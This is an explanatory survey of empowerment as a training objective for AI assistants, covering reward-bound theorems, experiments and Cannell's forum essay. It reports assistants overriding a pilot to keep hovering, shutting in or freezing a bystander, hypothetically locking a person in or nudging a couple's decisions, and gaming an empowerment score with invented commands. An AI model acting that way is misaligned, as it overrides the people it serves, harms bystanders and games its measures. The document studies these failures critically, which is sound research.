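Ji and colleagues prove a sounder result, which doesn't rely on a limit. An agent in a world with a finite number of states has learned a set of skills. It is then told the reward for being in each state, and uses whichever skill has the highest expected reward. The rewards are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance in every state. If J is the average reward of the best skill, and I is the information in nats that the later state gives about which skill the agent is using, then

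$$J \;\ge\; \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; \frac{I}{2}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

In the simplest version, the variance equals the number of states, N. With this scaling, splitting a state into finer ones doesn't change the mean or spread of a skill's reward, as long as the skill divides its time equally among the new states.

The proof starts by comparing any one skill with a random mixture of all of them. An agent that knows the rewards can do at least as well as the better of the two. Each has an average reward of zero over all the possible reward functions, so the better of the two is worth half the average gap between them. This gap is proportional to the distance between the skill's state probabilities p_z and those of the mixture, p̄:

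$$J \;\ge\; \frac{d_z}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad d_z^2 = N\sum_s \big(p_z(s)-\bar p(s)\big)^2$$

The second half of the proof shows that skills can't carry much information unless they are far from their mixture. The information is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is at most ln(1 + x), where x is the χ² divergence, a squared relative difference in probability. Since ln(1 + x) never exceeds c√x, the information is at most c times the typical distance. Combining this with the first half gives the bound.

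The guarantee is weak when there are many outcomes. If each skill always leads to its own outcome, then with two outcomes the true average reward is 0.80 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.34. With a hundred outcomes, the true average is 25.1 and the minimum is 2.3, so the minimum falls from 43% of the true average to 9%. Ji and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinct regions.

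The theorem also assumes that the agent identifies the best skill without error. It concerns an agent that uses its own skills, so applying it to a person with an assistant requires assuming that the person also identifies the best skill without error.

### More information, less reward

Suppose there are three rooms and two possible starting points. From the first, a person can enter room 1 or room 2 with certainty but can never reach room 3. From the second, they can aim for any room, and they reach it 80% of the time and end up in each of the others 10% of the time. The reward in each room has a variance of 3.

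| | Information | Guaranteed minimum reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, always reached | 1.00 bits (0.69 nats) | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Three rooms, reached 80% of the time | 0.66 bits (0.46 nats) | 0.23 | 1.03 |

The first starting point has more empowerment and a higher guaranteed minimum, but the second gives a higher reward. The same reversal occurs without the normal distribution. If the person wants to be in one particular room, chosen at random from the three, they succeed 67% of the time from the first starting point and 80% of the time from the second. Mutual information penalises unreliability heavily, but having a third option can help the person more than the lost reliability hurts them.

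Ji and colleagues make this point with the two-state and three-state agents described earlier, but they give the rewards a variance of 2 in one world and 3 in the other. With equal variances, the averages are 0.98 and 0.95, so their figures no longer reverse. The 80% example shows that their conclusion is still right.

### Control over tiny differences

The bound fails in continuous worlds where nearby states have similar rewards. As described earlier, an agent can have any amount of empowerment over targets inside a tiny ball. Ji and colleagues show that if the ball has radius r and the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, choosing a different skill changes the expected reward by at most 2γr.

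For example, suppose a robot arm lets a person place a cup at any of a million positions within half a millimetre of a point, and the value of a position changes by at most one unit per metre. With γ = 0.95, the person has 18.9 bits of empowerment, but the best position is worth at most 0.00095 units more than the worst. A choice between two shelves a metre apart gives only 0.95 bits, but the better shelf can be worth 0.95 units more than the other.

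This doesn't contradict the theorem for finite worlds, because that theorem assumes each state's reward is independent of the others. Under that assumption, two almost identical positions could differ in value as much as two positions in different cities. In most physical settings, positions that close together have similar value, so the assumption fails where a precise machine can raise empowerment most easily.

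### When some states matter more

The bound also assumes that all states, and all differences between states, matter equally. Ji and colleagues show that when this is false, the guaranteed minimum must be multiplied by √λ, where λ is the variance of the reward in the direction the agent cares about least (λ = 1 when the assumption holds). If one difference between states has a hundredth of the usual variance, the minimum falls to a tenth of its original value. If the agent is indifferent to even one difference, the minimum is zero.

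The paper proves that the true benefit can be as low as the minimum of zero, though it may be higher. For any amount of information and any fixed total variance of rewards, there is a finite world in which the agent has that much information and gains nothing by choosing among its skills. The rewards in that world vary only in ways that the skills can't affect. The dusty shelf is an everyday example if the person doesn't care about dust.

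*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges a similar limit. For other reward priors, its argument would need a correction term that favours states people are more likely to want. A designer could supply one from general knowledge, for example that people care more about jobs than dust. But the assistant would then rely on at least a rough model of human preferences, and the guarantee would depend on that model's accuracy.

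### A floor and a ranking

The theorems about empowerment set only a minimum on the reward, which rules out very low rewards at high empowerment but allows the reward to fall as empowerment rises. Similarly, a savings account that guarantees at least 3% interest may pay less than one that guarantees at least 2%, because the second account can pay more than its minimum.

A lower bound on the person's reward can show that a change is an improvement only if it is higher than the reward they already get. In the world with three rooms, even perfect control over all of them gives only 1.10 nats of empowerment, which guarantees a reward of at least 0.54. The person already gets 0.98 from one starting point and 1.03 from the other, so the bound can never show an improvement in this world.

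An optimiser picks the option with the highest score, so the scores must rank options in the same order as the rewards, at least among the options it considers. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward, and proves that, trivial cases aside, no proxy is unhackable across all possible policies. The paper also finds conditions under which unhackable proxies exist for a limited set of policies. These results apply to empowerment only by analogy, because effective empowerment depends on the person's whole pattern of behaviour and is not an ordinary reward attached to states.

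Empowerment might still rank most options correctly in practice. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, cite the long-horizon theorem as inspiration for using effective empowerment to compare AI agents without scoring their tasks. In three of four web-browsing domains, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than navigating the site. Across all the web tasks, the correlation was only 0.39.

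The exceptions show how the score can go wrong. One model did poorly on tasks in a copy of the Reddit website but had fairly high empowerment, because it went to external sites, including the real Reddit, in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test where all three models failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and the estimate counted this variety as influence.

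Song and colleagues measured the empowerment of agents pursuing other goals, and didn't train any agent to raise it. This difference matters because, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains, a policy optimised for a proxy can do worse than ordinary behaviour even when the proxy correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. In the customer-service test, an agent rewarded for its empowerment score could have raised the score by inventing more invalid commands.

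## Have assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment helped?

Since 2020, researchers have trained several assistants to raise a person's empowerment, or a substitute that is easier to compute, and checked whether the person did better. The person usually did better in short tasks. But most of these people were simulated, and in one set of experiments the assistant helped its user in ways that left someone else worse off.

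### A replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics

The proposal predates these experiments. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of 1942, which require a robot to protect humans from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. They shared these aims but doubted that a robot could follow rules written in ordinary language, since even courts disagree about what counts as harm. They proposed instead that the robot choose its actions to raise three quantities.

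| Quantity | Whose actions | Who perceives the effect | Corresponding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The human's | The human | Protect humans |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's | The robot | Obey |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot | Preserve itself |

A robot that acts to raise a person's empowerment doesn't need a definition of harm to have a reason to prevent death and injury, because a dead person has no empowerment and an injured one usually has less. In one simulation, a laser bars a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them walk past, and low when the robot stands next to them and gets in their way. This gives the robot a reason to block the beam, but only while the person is close enough to cross it.

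Transfer empowerment rewards the robot for reacting consistently. If the robot always moves when the person waves, the person can learn to use the wave as a command. But the measure doesn't depend on what the reaction is, so a robot that reliably backs away when someone beckons scores as well as one that reliably comes.

The three quantities can conflict. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character maximised a weighted sum of empowerments over two steps. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion first saved itself, let the player take minor damage, and then killed the player's attacker. This violates Asimov's order of priority, but it may have been in the player's interest, because a living companion can go on helping. Salge and Polani conjecture, but did not test, that human empowerment with a long enough horizon would produce the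 other two drives on its own, since a working, responsive robot adds to what its owner can do later.

They call the horizon a "critical limitation" of the proposal. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but it would have to look much further ahead to accept environmental laws, which restrict people now and benefit them later. They therefore consider the method best suited to preventing immediate obstruction and don't offer it as a complete account of ethical behaviour. Their simulations involved no people, but they cite a study of manual control in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

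### Moving blocks for someone with an unknown goal

Du and colleagues compared an assistant that raises empowerment with one that infers goals. In their gridworld, heavy blocks trap a simulated person who always heads straight for a goal. The assistant can move a block to a neighbouring free cell, and it sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. The empowerment assistant estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The goal-inferring assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it whenever the person moves.

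Each scenario had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
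| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, the assistant learned nothing more from watching them, and both were stuck. The empowerment assistant did not rely on a list of goals, but the person took longer to reach the goal. From the centre, they needed 87% more steps than with the assistant that had the right goal on a short list.

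The competitor's weakness explains part of this result. Standing still beside a block strongly suggests where a person wants to go, and an assistant that made that inference would move the block. Du and colleagues suggest that the assistant infer goals when it can and switch to empowerment in situations like this one.

### Two pilots for one lander

The same paper tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game that players find very difficult. The player fires a main engine and two side engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program received each command and could replace any that it rated much worse than the best available one. The copilot wasn't given the flags' location, but it had a record of the player's last 20 actions.

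Channel capacity takes too long to compute while someone is playing, so Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the lander's final positions across 10 random trajectories simulated from each state. Variance and empowerment can disagree, as three cases on a line show. In the cases where the agent has a choice, the variance is calculated as if the agent picks each end position equally often.

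| Where the agent ends up | Variance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At 0 or 10, as it chooses | 25 | 1.00 bit |
| At any whole number from 0 to 10, as it chooses | 10 | 3.46 bits |
| At 0 or 10, by chance | 25 | 0 bits |

Variance rewards distance between outcomes instead of their number, and it counts the effects of chance as if they were the agent's own. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes noise is weak and the same everywhere. In the gridworld, the substitute kept the success rate at 99% or more, but the person needed 8.79 steps from a corner and 6.71 from the centre. In Lunar Lander, the player and the copilot control the same craft, so the variance describes where random commands could take the lander, whoever gives them.

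The copilot's reward was

$$R = R_{\text{landing}} + 0.001 \times \text{variance}$$

where the first term depended on landing at the flags. The experiment therefore tested whether a small bonus for variance improves a copilot that is already learning to land. It did not test whether empowerment can replace a reward for the task.

In a preliminary test with simulated pilots, the bonus usually helped. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 30.7% of attempts with the bonus-trained copilot, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 11.6% alone. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the two copilots were about equal, at 37.3% and 38.4%. A pilot that never did anything landed 9.7% of the time with the bonus-trained copilot and 5.9% with the ordinary one. Because that pilot had no influence for a copilot to amplify, at least this gain came from the copilot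 flying better.

The human players practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 with each copilot, in an order that varied between players, without being told how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus-trained copilot and 17% with the ordinary one (standard deviations of 7 and 9 points), a highly significant difference. The study compared the copilots only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either one improved on flying alone.

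Players agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Some players noticed that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side engines. With a larger weight on the bonus, the copilot hovered instead of landing, which the next section discusses.

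### Learning which actions matter

Simulated trajectories become impractical in complicated worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces them with an estimate that the assistant learns from experience. One neural network scores how well a later state s⁺ fits the present state s, the assistant's action a_R and the person's action a_H. Another makes the same judgement without seeing the person's action. Both learn by picking out the state that really followed from a batch of states that followed other moments. Apart from a constant, the difference between their scores approximates

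$$\log_2\frac{P(s^+\mid s, a_R, a_H)}{P(s^+\mid s, a_R)}$$

and the assistant receives this difference as its reward. For example, someone might end up in the kitchen 40% of the time overall, but 80% of the time after turning left. If they turn left and later appear in the kitchen, the assistant earns log₂(0.8/0.4), or 1 bit. The average over many such events is the information that the person's action carries about the later state.

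The paper repeated the block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but ended with similar rewards. With more blocks, the new method did much better, while the older one did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together in a small kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded behaviour played the part of the person. The table shows the average reward with each kind of assistant. The column for inferred rewards is for an assistant that uses the person's behaviour to work out what they want.

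| Kitchen | New method | Inferred rewards | Older empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method earned the highest reward in every kitchen, but its lead over the two other trained assistants makes it look better than it was, because random actions matched or beat both of them almost everywhere. In Cramped Room, random actions earned more than 13 times as much as the older empowerment method. The new method did improve on random actions, a weak baseline, by 21%, 40% and 32%.

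One recorded episode shows that the assistant learned to follow the person's lead. It waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full and topping it up might have produced a meal sooner.

Another experiment in the paper varied how far ahead the assistant plans. With an outer discount of 0, which rules out planning ahead, the assistant did far worse than with the standard 0.9, which corresponds to planning about ten steps ahead. That makes sense if freeing someone takes several moves and the early ones don't give them new options. The experiment didn't vary the inner discount, so it doesn't show how far into the person's future an assistant should look. A discount of 0.9 is also far from the limit near 1 that the paper's theorem about reward requires.

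No real people took part in these experiments. The method needs a record of the person's actions, which can be hard to observe outside a game, and it assumes that the person and the assistant perceive the same state. The paper warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping anyone.

### Writing the predictable parts of a program

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies empowerment to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often propose a long block that begins well but then implements the wrong thing. To prevent this, the method trains the assistant to write only predictable code and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

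The training needs only finished programs. A computer cuts each program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the text after the cut is. It then keeps the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{program so far}) < \eta$$

and trains the assistant to produce it. In the simulated experiments, η was 0.32, which means that the continuation as a whole had to have a probability above 80%. If the next four tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.3, the first three together have a probability of 0.84 and all four have 0.25. The assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

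The rule limits the total probability, so it can also stop where there is nothing to decide. If each token is 99% certain, the total probability falls below 80% at the 23rd token.

The connection with empowerment is an upper bound. With a discount of 0, the paper measures how much the programmer's next token tells us about the text that follows, and this can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

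$$I(\text{next token};\ \text{future text}) \le H(\text{next token})$$

A predictable token gives the programmer little empowerment, so the assistant may as well write it. The rule approximates the uncertainty using only the improbability of the token the programmer wrote.

Like the count of dust patterns on a shelf, this measure does not depend on whether a difference matters. The paper's state is the whole program, including the token the programmer has just typed, so the next state reveals the token exactly and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Choosing between "total" and "result" as a variable name counts as a full bit if both are equally likely, although the program runs identically either way. Conversely, a comparison that is "less than" in 95% of programs looks routine even in a program that needs "less than or equal to". The rule finds what is hard to predict, which is often,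 but not always, what matters.

In the simulations, one language model played the programmer and accepted or rejected another's suggestions on 554 competitive programming problems. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test, with the share for the best-performing alternative assistant in brackets.

| Assistant's model | Gemma 3 27B as programmer | Llama 3.3 70B as programmer |
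|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% (7.0%) | 28.2% (17.0%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% (10.1%) | 21.8% (19.8%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% (10.1%) | 24.9% (17.4%) |

The alternatives included untrained models and models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The new assistant did best in all six comparisons, although its two-point lead for Qwen3 8B is about one standard error. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over one kind of trained alternative. The improvement over the best alternative in each comparison ranges from 10% to 151%. None of the comparisons tested the simulated programmer working alone.

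Acceptance rates were a poor guide to usefulness. When Llama played the programmer, it accepted more suggestions from untrained assistants limited to ten tokens, but fewer of the resulting programs worked.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant. Each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The other assistant was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

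| | Trained by the predictability rule | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. A smaller majority, 61%, found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

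These results show that people liked the assistant and kept more of what they accepted from it. They don't show that it helped anyone finish a program, because the study did not report success rates. By the averages in the table, people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and the study did not compare it with an equally brief assistant trained in another way, so brevity may explain much of the preference.

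The study also used a much looser rule than the simulations. After a pilot study, the researchers chose η = 4, which allows any continuation with a total probability above 6%. With this setting, the assistant in the example above would also write the fourth token. The simulated and human results therefore come from assistants with quite different thresholds for what counts as obvious.

### Short tasks and short horizons

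Across these experiments, 38 real people used an assistant, and only the 20 who played Lunar Lander provided evidence about task success. The results are encouraging for a new method, but they reveal little about the horizon problem because none of the tasks had consequences that unfolded over months or years. The coding assistant looked one step ahead, and the simulated people in the first gridworld needed about five steps to reach their goals.

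In the block-moving task, freeing the trapped person also raises their empowerment at every horizon, so a designer could choose the horizon badly and still get a perfect result. A person shut into a corner can be in only one cell, so their empowerment is zero however far ahead the assistant looks. Once the assistant opens a way out, and if the person can also stand still, they can reach at least two cells after one step and never fewer after that.

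A harder test would compare different inner horizons on a choice where the answer depends on the horizon, such as the earlier choice between A's four dead ends and B's doubling options. None of these experiments ran that test.

### When helping one person harms another

The assistants discussed so far each served one person with nobody else around. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. In its gridworlds, the user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, in some versions after fetching a key. They aren't competing, and both can stand on the goal at once. Both are programs that follow planned routes. The assistant doesn't know either one's goal and learns to raise only the user's empowerment.

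To estimate empowerment, the program tries each of a person's possible first actions, lets everyone move at random up to a horizon of three steps, and measures how much information the person's final position gives about the first action. This estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment, not on effective empowerment as Yang and colleagues describe it. Someone who always takes the same route has zero effective empowerment, but their estimate can be above zero.

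In the first example, the user starts in a corner behind a box, and the bystander is in a narrow hallway. The assistant frees the user by pushing the box across the end of the hallway, which shuts the bystander in. During training, the user's empowerment and reward rose while the bystander's fell. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, but its objective did not favour this harmless option.

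The same thing happened in three variants:

- An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.
- An assistant without a body, which could move any box from a distance, also blocked the bystander.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander for four steps learned to do so more and more often during training.

A plausible explanation for the freezing is that the user can't walk through the bystander, so a bystander who wanders makes the results of the user's actions less predictable. Holding the bystander still removes this noise, which raises the user's empowerment.

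Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on the variance substitute, the number of states the user can reach, and the entropy of the user's final state. All of these assistants harmed the bystander in all four examples, so the effect did not depend on one particular formula.

Whether the assistant harmed the bystander depended on the layout. When the researchers moved the keys and goals around in the first example, the assistant harmed the bystander in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. But all 110 versions kept the same walls, with a passage that one box could close. A later revision of the paper used 400 random layouts, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of cases, depending on the setting. An assistant that pursued the user's goal instead did so in 49% to 96% of cases. Both assistants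 ignored the bystander, and harm was more common without the empowerment objective, so that objective was not the main cause.

The revision also states a condition for harm. It compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant and considers actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions η more times than the reference, each costs the bystander at least δ bits, and everything else it does differently gives back at most ε bits, then the bystander loses overall whenever

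$$\eta\,\delta > \varepsilon$$

For instance, if an assistant closes a passage two extra times and each closure reduces the bystander's empowerment by half a bit, the bystander is worse off unless the assistant restores at least one bit in other ways. This simple accounting doesn't predict how often an assistant will learn to take such actions, but a designer can use it to identify passages or resources that the bystander needs and the assistant can close off.

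One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. An assistant trained this way raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 harmful layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly compared with an assistant that served only the user. The assistant would also still harm the bystander if the user gained more than the bystander lost. For example, if the user goes from 4 options to 16 and the bystander from 4 to 2, the total rises by one bit.

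A longer horizon would not solve the problem of harm to bystanders. Suppose the assistant can push a box left, which locks a bystander in a cupboard, or right, which blocks one of the ten cells the user could otherwise reach. Once the horizon is long enough for the user to reach every available cell, the user's empowerment is 3.32 bits with the box on the left and 3.17 bits with it on the right, so the assistant pushes it left. Extending the horizon further doesn't change these figures, because the calculation leaves out the bystander's loss at any horizon. A longer horizon would protect the bystander only if the user's later options depended on that person, for example if the bystander repaired the heating.

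## Would such an assistant stop people from using their options, and would a longer horizon help?

In the Lunar Lander study, Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 on the copilot's bonus for varied positions and chose 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. A craft in the air can reach more positions than one on the ground, so staying up earns a larger bonus, even though the pilot is trying to land.

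*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns of the same conflict outside games. It says that perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment is that people have goals that rule out other goals. A couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that protects their options would have a reason to discourage them from having one.

### Paying for options by the step

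In both cases, the assistant earns a reward at every step for the options the person has at that moment. Landing or having a child uses up some of those options, which permanently lowers the reward. If the person puts off the decision, the assistant keeps earning the higher reward.

A rough calculation shows that when the outer discount is closer to 1, so that later steps count for more, a smaller weight on options is enough to keep the craft in the air. Suppose landing earns the copilot 100 points once, a hovering craft has a variance of 20, a landed one has none, and the weight on the variance is c. With an outer discount of 0.99, hovering forever is worth 20c × 100, or 2,000c points, so the copilot lands if c is below 0.05 and hovers if it is above. With an outer discount of 0.999, hovering forever is worth 20,000c points, and the threshold falls to 0.005.

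The corridor of five cells gives a similar result without any task reward. Suppose a person in cell 5 wants to leave through a one-way door at the right-hand end, which the assistant can lock, and the model has a single state for "outside". At a long inner horizon, empowerment is 2.58 bits in the corridor with the door open, 2.32 bits with it locked, and zero outside, the same as in the trapdoor example. If the assistant leaves the door open, it collects 2.58 bits now and nothing afterwards. If it locks the door, it collects 2.32 bits at every step, for a total of 23.2 bits with an outer discount of 0.9.

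The assistant scores higher by locking the door whenever the outer discount is above 0.10. With a one-step inner horizon, the person has 1.58 bits with the door open and 1 bit with it locked, so the threshold rises to 0.37. Lengthening either horizon therefore gives the assistant more reason to lock the person in.

The assistant may not need to lock the door in advance. If its calculation assumes that the door will stay as it is, an open door counts as an option even when the assistant always shuts it just before the person gets there. The assistant is then rewarded with up to 2.58 bits a step for an exit that nobody can use. To prevent this, a designer has to include the assistant's own future behaviour in the calculation.

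The incentive is weaker if the assistant maximises effective empowerment. Someone who pushes at the locked door at every step is predictable, so they have zero bits of effective empowerment, the same as someone outside, and the assistant gains nothing by keeping them in. But if the person gives up on the door and walks left or right with equal probability, each step can carry up to 1 bit, so the assistant gains by stopping anyone from leaving who will find something else to do inside.

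### A decision with a deadline

Many options also disappear if the person waits. Suppose a couple have ten years in which they could have a child, and we measure their options by the outcomes they can reach within a year. While the decision is open, they have 20 outcomes (4.32 bits), 16 without a child and 4 with one. If they have the child, they have 4 outcomes (2 bits) for the next twenty years. After that, the family has 64 outcomes (6 bits), because the model includes what the grown child does. If they let the ten years pass, they have 16 outcomes (4 bits) from then on.

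| | Total over 30 years | Total over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Child now | 100 bits | 280 bits |
| No child | 123 bits | 243 bits |

An assistant that adds up empowerment over thirty years favours the couple having no child. It can bring this about without forbidding anything, by finding reasons to wait until the ten years are over. If it adds up sixty years instead, it favours having a child at once. Neither total depends on whether the couple want a child, so the longer horizon only replaces pressure not to have one with pressure to have one.

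### Cannell's case for looking further ahead

Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, that conflicts like these come from planning over too short a horizon. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals seek the same means. Knowledge, money, health and allies help both someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to build a cathedral. An assistant that gets people these things helps them whatever their goals are, so it doesn't need a detailed model of their values.

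The argument has a mathematical form. Suppose a person's values are a discounted sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,u(s_t)$$

where u is how good each state is for that person. Cannell holds that as γ approaches 1, the plan that maximises long-run empowerment becomes the same as the plan that maximises this sum, for almost any reasonable u. He calls the shared plan a "golden path". He also thinks that the values which depart furthest from empowerment are the ones most likely to change over time, so building them permanently into an AI could be disastrous.

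The "almost" in Cannell's title makes an exception for the short term. An expensive dinner leaves a person with less money, so an assistant that cared only about long-run empowerment would always advise against it. Cannell proposes that the assistant learn what people enjoy in the short term, which he considers the easier problem, and use empowerment for the distant future, where learning values is hard.

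He also argues that at least one of four claims must be true: far-sighted agents don't converge on seeking power, approximate empowerment is useless as a drive for advanced AI, such an AI won't model itself and others, or an altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises. A commenter on the essay replied that all four could be false. The locked corridor suggests how the last claim could be false, since an altruistic AI would also have to let people give up options.

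### The lander with limited fuel

Another commenter on Cannell's essay cited the copilot as evidence that empowerment is unsafe to maximise. Cannell answered that hovering "only maximizes myopic empowerment". A real lander has limited fuel, a crash would kill the crew, and after a safe landing they could carry on a mission for years. He argued that landing safely therefore gives the most empowerment over that longer period.

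We can test this by adding fuel to the example. Suppose the crew have 4 bits of empowerment while in the air, enough fuel for 50 steps, and no empowerment after a crash. The table shows total empowerment over 200 steps, without discounting, for a barren landing site and then for a rich one.

| Plan | 2 bits on the ground | 6 bits on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Land at once | 400 bits | 1,200 bits |
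| Hover until the fuel runs out and crash | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Hover for 50 steps, then land | 500 bits | 1,100 bits |

An assistant that adds up only 40 steps would hover over the barren site, because hovering yields 160 bits and landing yields 80. Over 200 steps, hovering until the crash is the worst plan at either site, so Cannell is right that a longer horizon makes the assistant land. But if limited fuel is the only reason to land, it waits until the last safe moment. It lands at once only if the ground offers more options than the air. It would also choose the site with the most options, which may not be the one the pilot wants.

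A fuller model of the world helps in the corridor too. Suppose the door leads to 100 places instead of a single state called "outside", and a person who has left can reach any of them. Everyone outside then has 6.64 bits of empowerment at a long horizon. With an outer discount of 0.9, letting the person leave is worth 66.5 bits to the assistant, and locking the door is worth 23.2. The assistant opens the door because the model now includes what the person can do after leaving.

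Cannell's reply fails when the act the person wants ends the modelled future. In the original game, a successful landing completes the task, and the pilot has no later mission in which to use new options. The same problem arises for an assistant that helps an engineer finish a bridge if its model covers only the building work. The engineer can change the design until the bridge is finished, after which the model contains no more choices. A longer horizon adds only steps in which nothing happens, and makes delay more attractive.

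### Does one path suit every goal?

The claim that far-sighted people share a path is false in the plain corridor. Suppose two perfectly patient people start in the middle, and one wants to spend as much time as possible in cell 1 and the other in cell 5. They walk in opposite directions from the first step. Long-run empowerment is 2.32 bits in every cell, so it gives no reason to prefer either plan, and the agreement that Cannell expects as γ approaches 1 never appears.

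Long-run empowerment does give the assistant a reason to help if both people need the same thing first. Suppose locked doors shut off cells 1 and 5, and only the assistant can reach the key. The person can then reach three cells, and opening the doors raises their long-run empowerment from 1.58 bits to 2.32. Both people benefit. But if the key breaks after one use, the assistant has to pick a door, and both doors add the same amount. Long-run empowerment can therefore guide the assistant when someone lacks a resource or could lose something for good, but when two uses of a resource leave equally many options, it doesn't favour the one the person wants.

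A flat landscape can be an advantage for an assistant, because it has no reason to interfere if it gains nothing by steering a person. Cannell describes an experiment from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) in which an assistant tried to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The leader wanted a reward at the end of a tunnel, but the assistant didn't know about the reward. With a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked the tunnel to keep the leader out of a place with few options, but with a longer horizon it moved out of the way.

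A plausible explanation is that the leader could walk back out. With three steps, an agent at the end of a long tunnel can reach 4 cells (2 bits), while an agent on a large open floor can reach 25 (4.64 bits). With enough steps to leave the tunnel and cross the floor, both can reach the same number of cells. The longer horizon removed the assistant's incentive to keep the leader out of the tunnel, but gave it no information about why the leader wanted to go there. If the tunnel had been one-way, that incentive would have remained at every horizon.

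### When to spend

Money is the clearest example of an option that people have to give up to benefit from it. In comments on the essay, Charlie Steiner and Steven Byrnes objected that an assistant devoted to a person's empowerment would want the person to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long-term view favours saving, but replied that many purchases only convert one kind of empowerment into another. For example, an evening out turns money into friendships, and a submarine trip turns it into knowledge and a good story. He granted that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception.

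As with the dusty shelf, the effect on empowerment depends on what the state includes. The evening out raises empowerment if the state describes friendships in detail, and lowers it if the state contains only a bank balance.

Cannell also suggests matching the assistant's discount to the person's impatience. This would make the assistant more willing to trade distant options for near ones, but it still wouldn't value enjoyment. Suppose 100 dollars could buy either any one of 16 things tomorrow, a choice worth 4 bits, or a meal tonight that leaves no trace by morning. The meal adds nothing to the person's options at any later time, so the assistant would favor keeping the money at every discount above zero.

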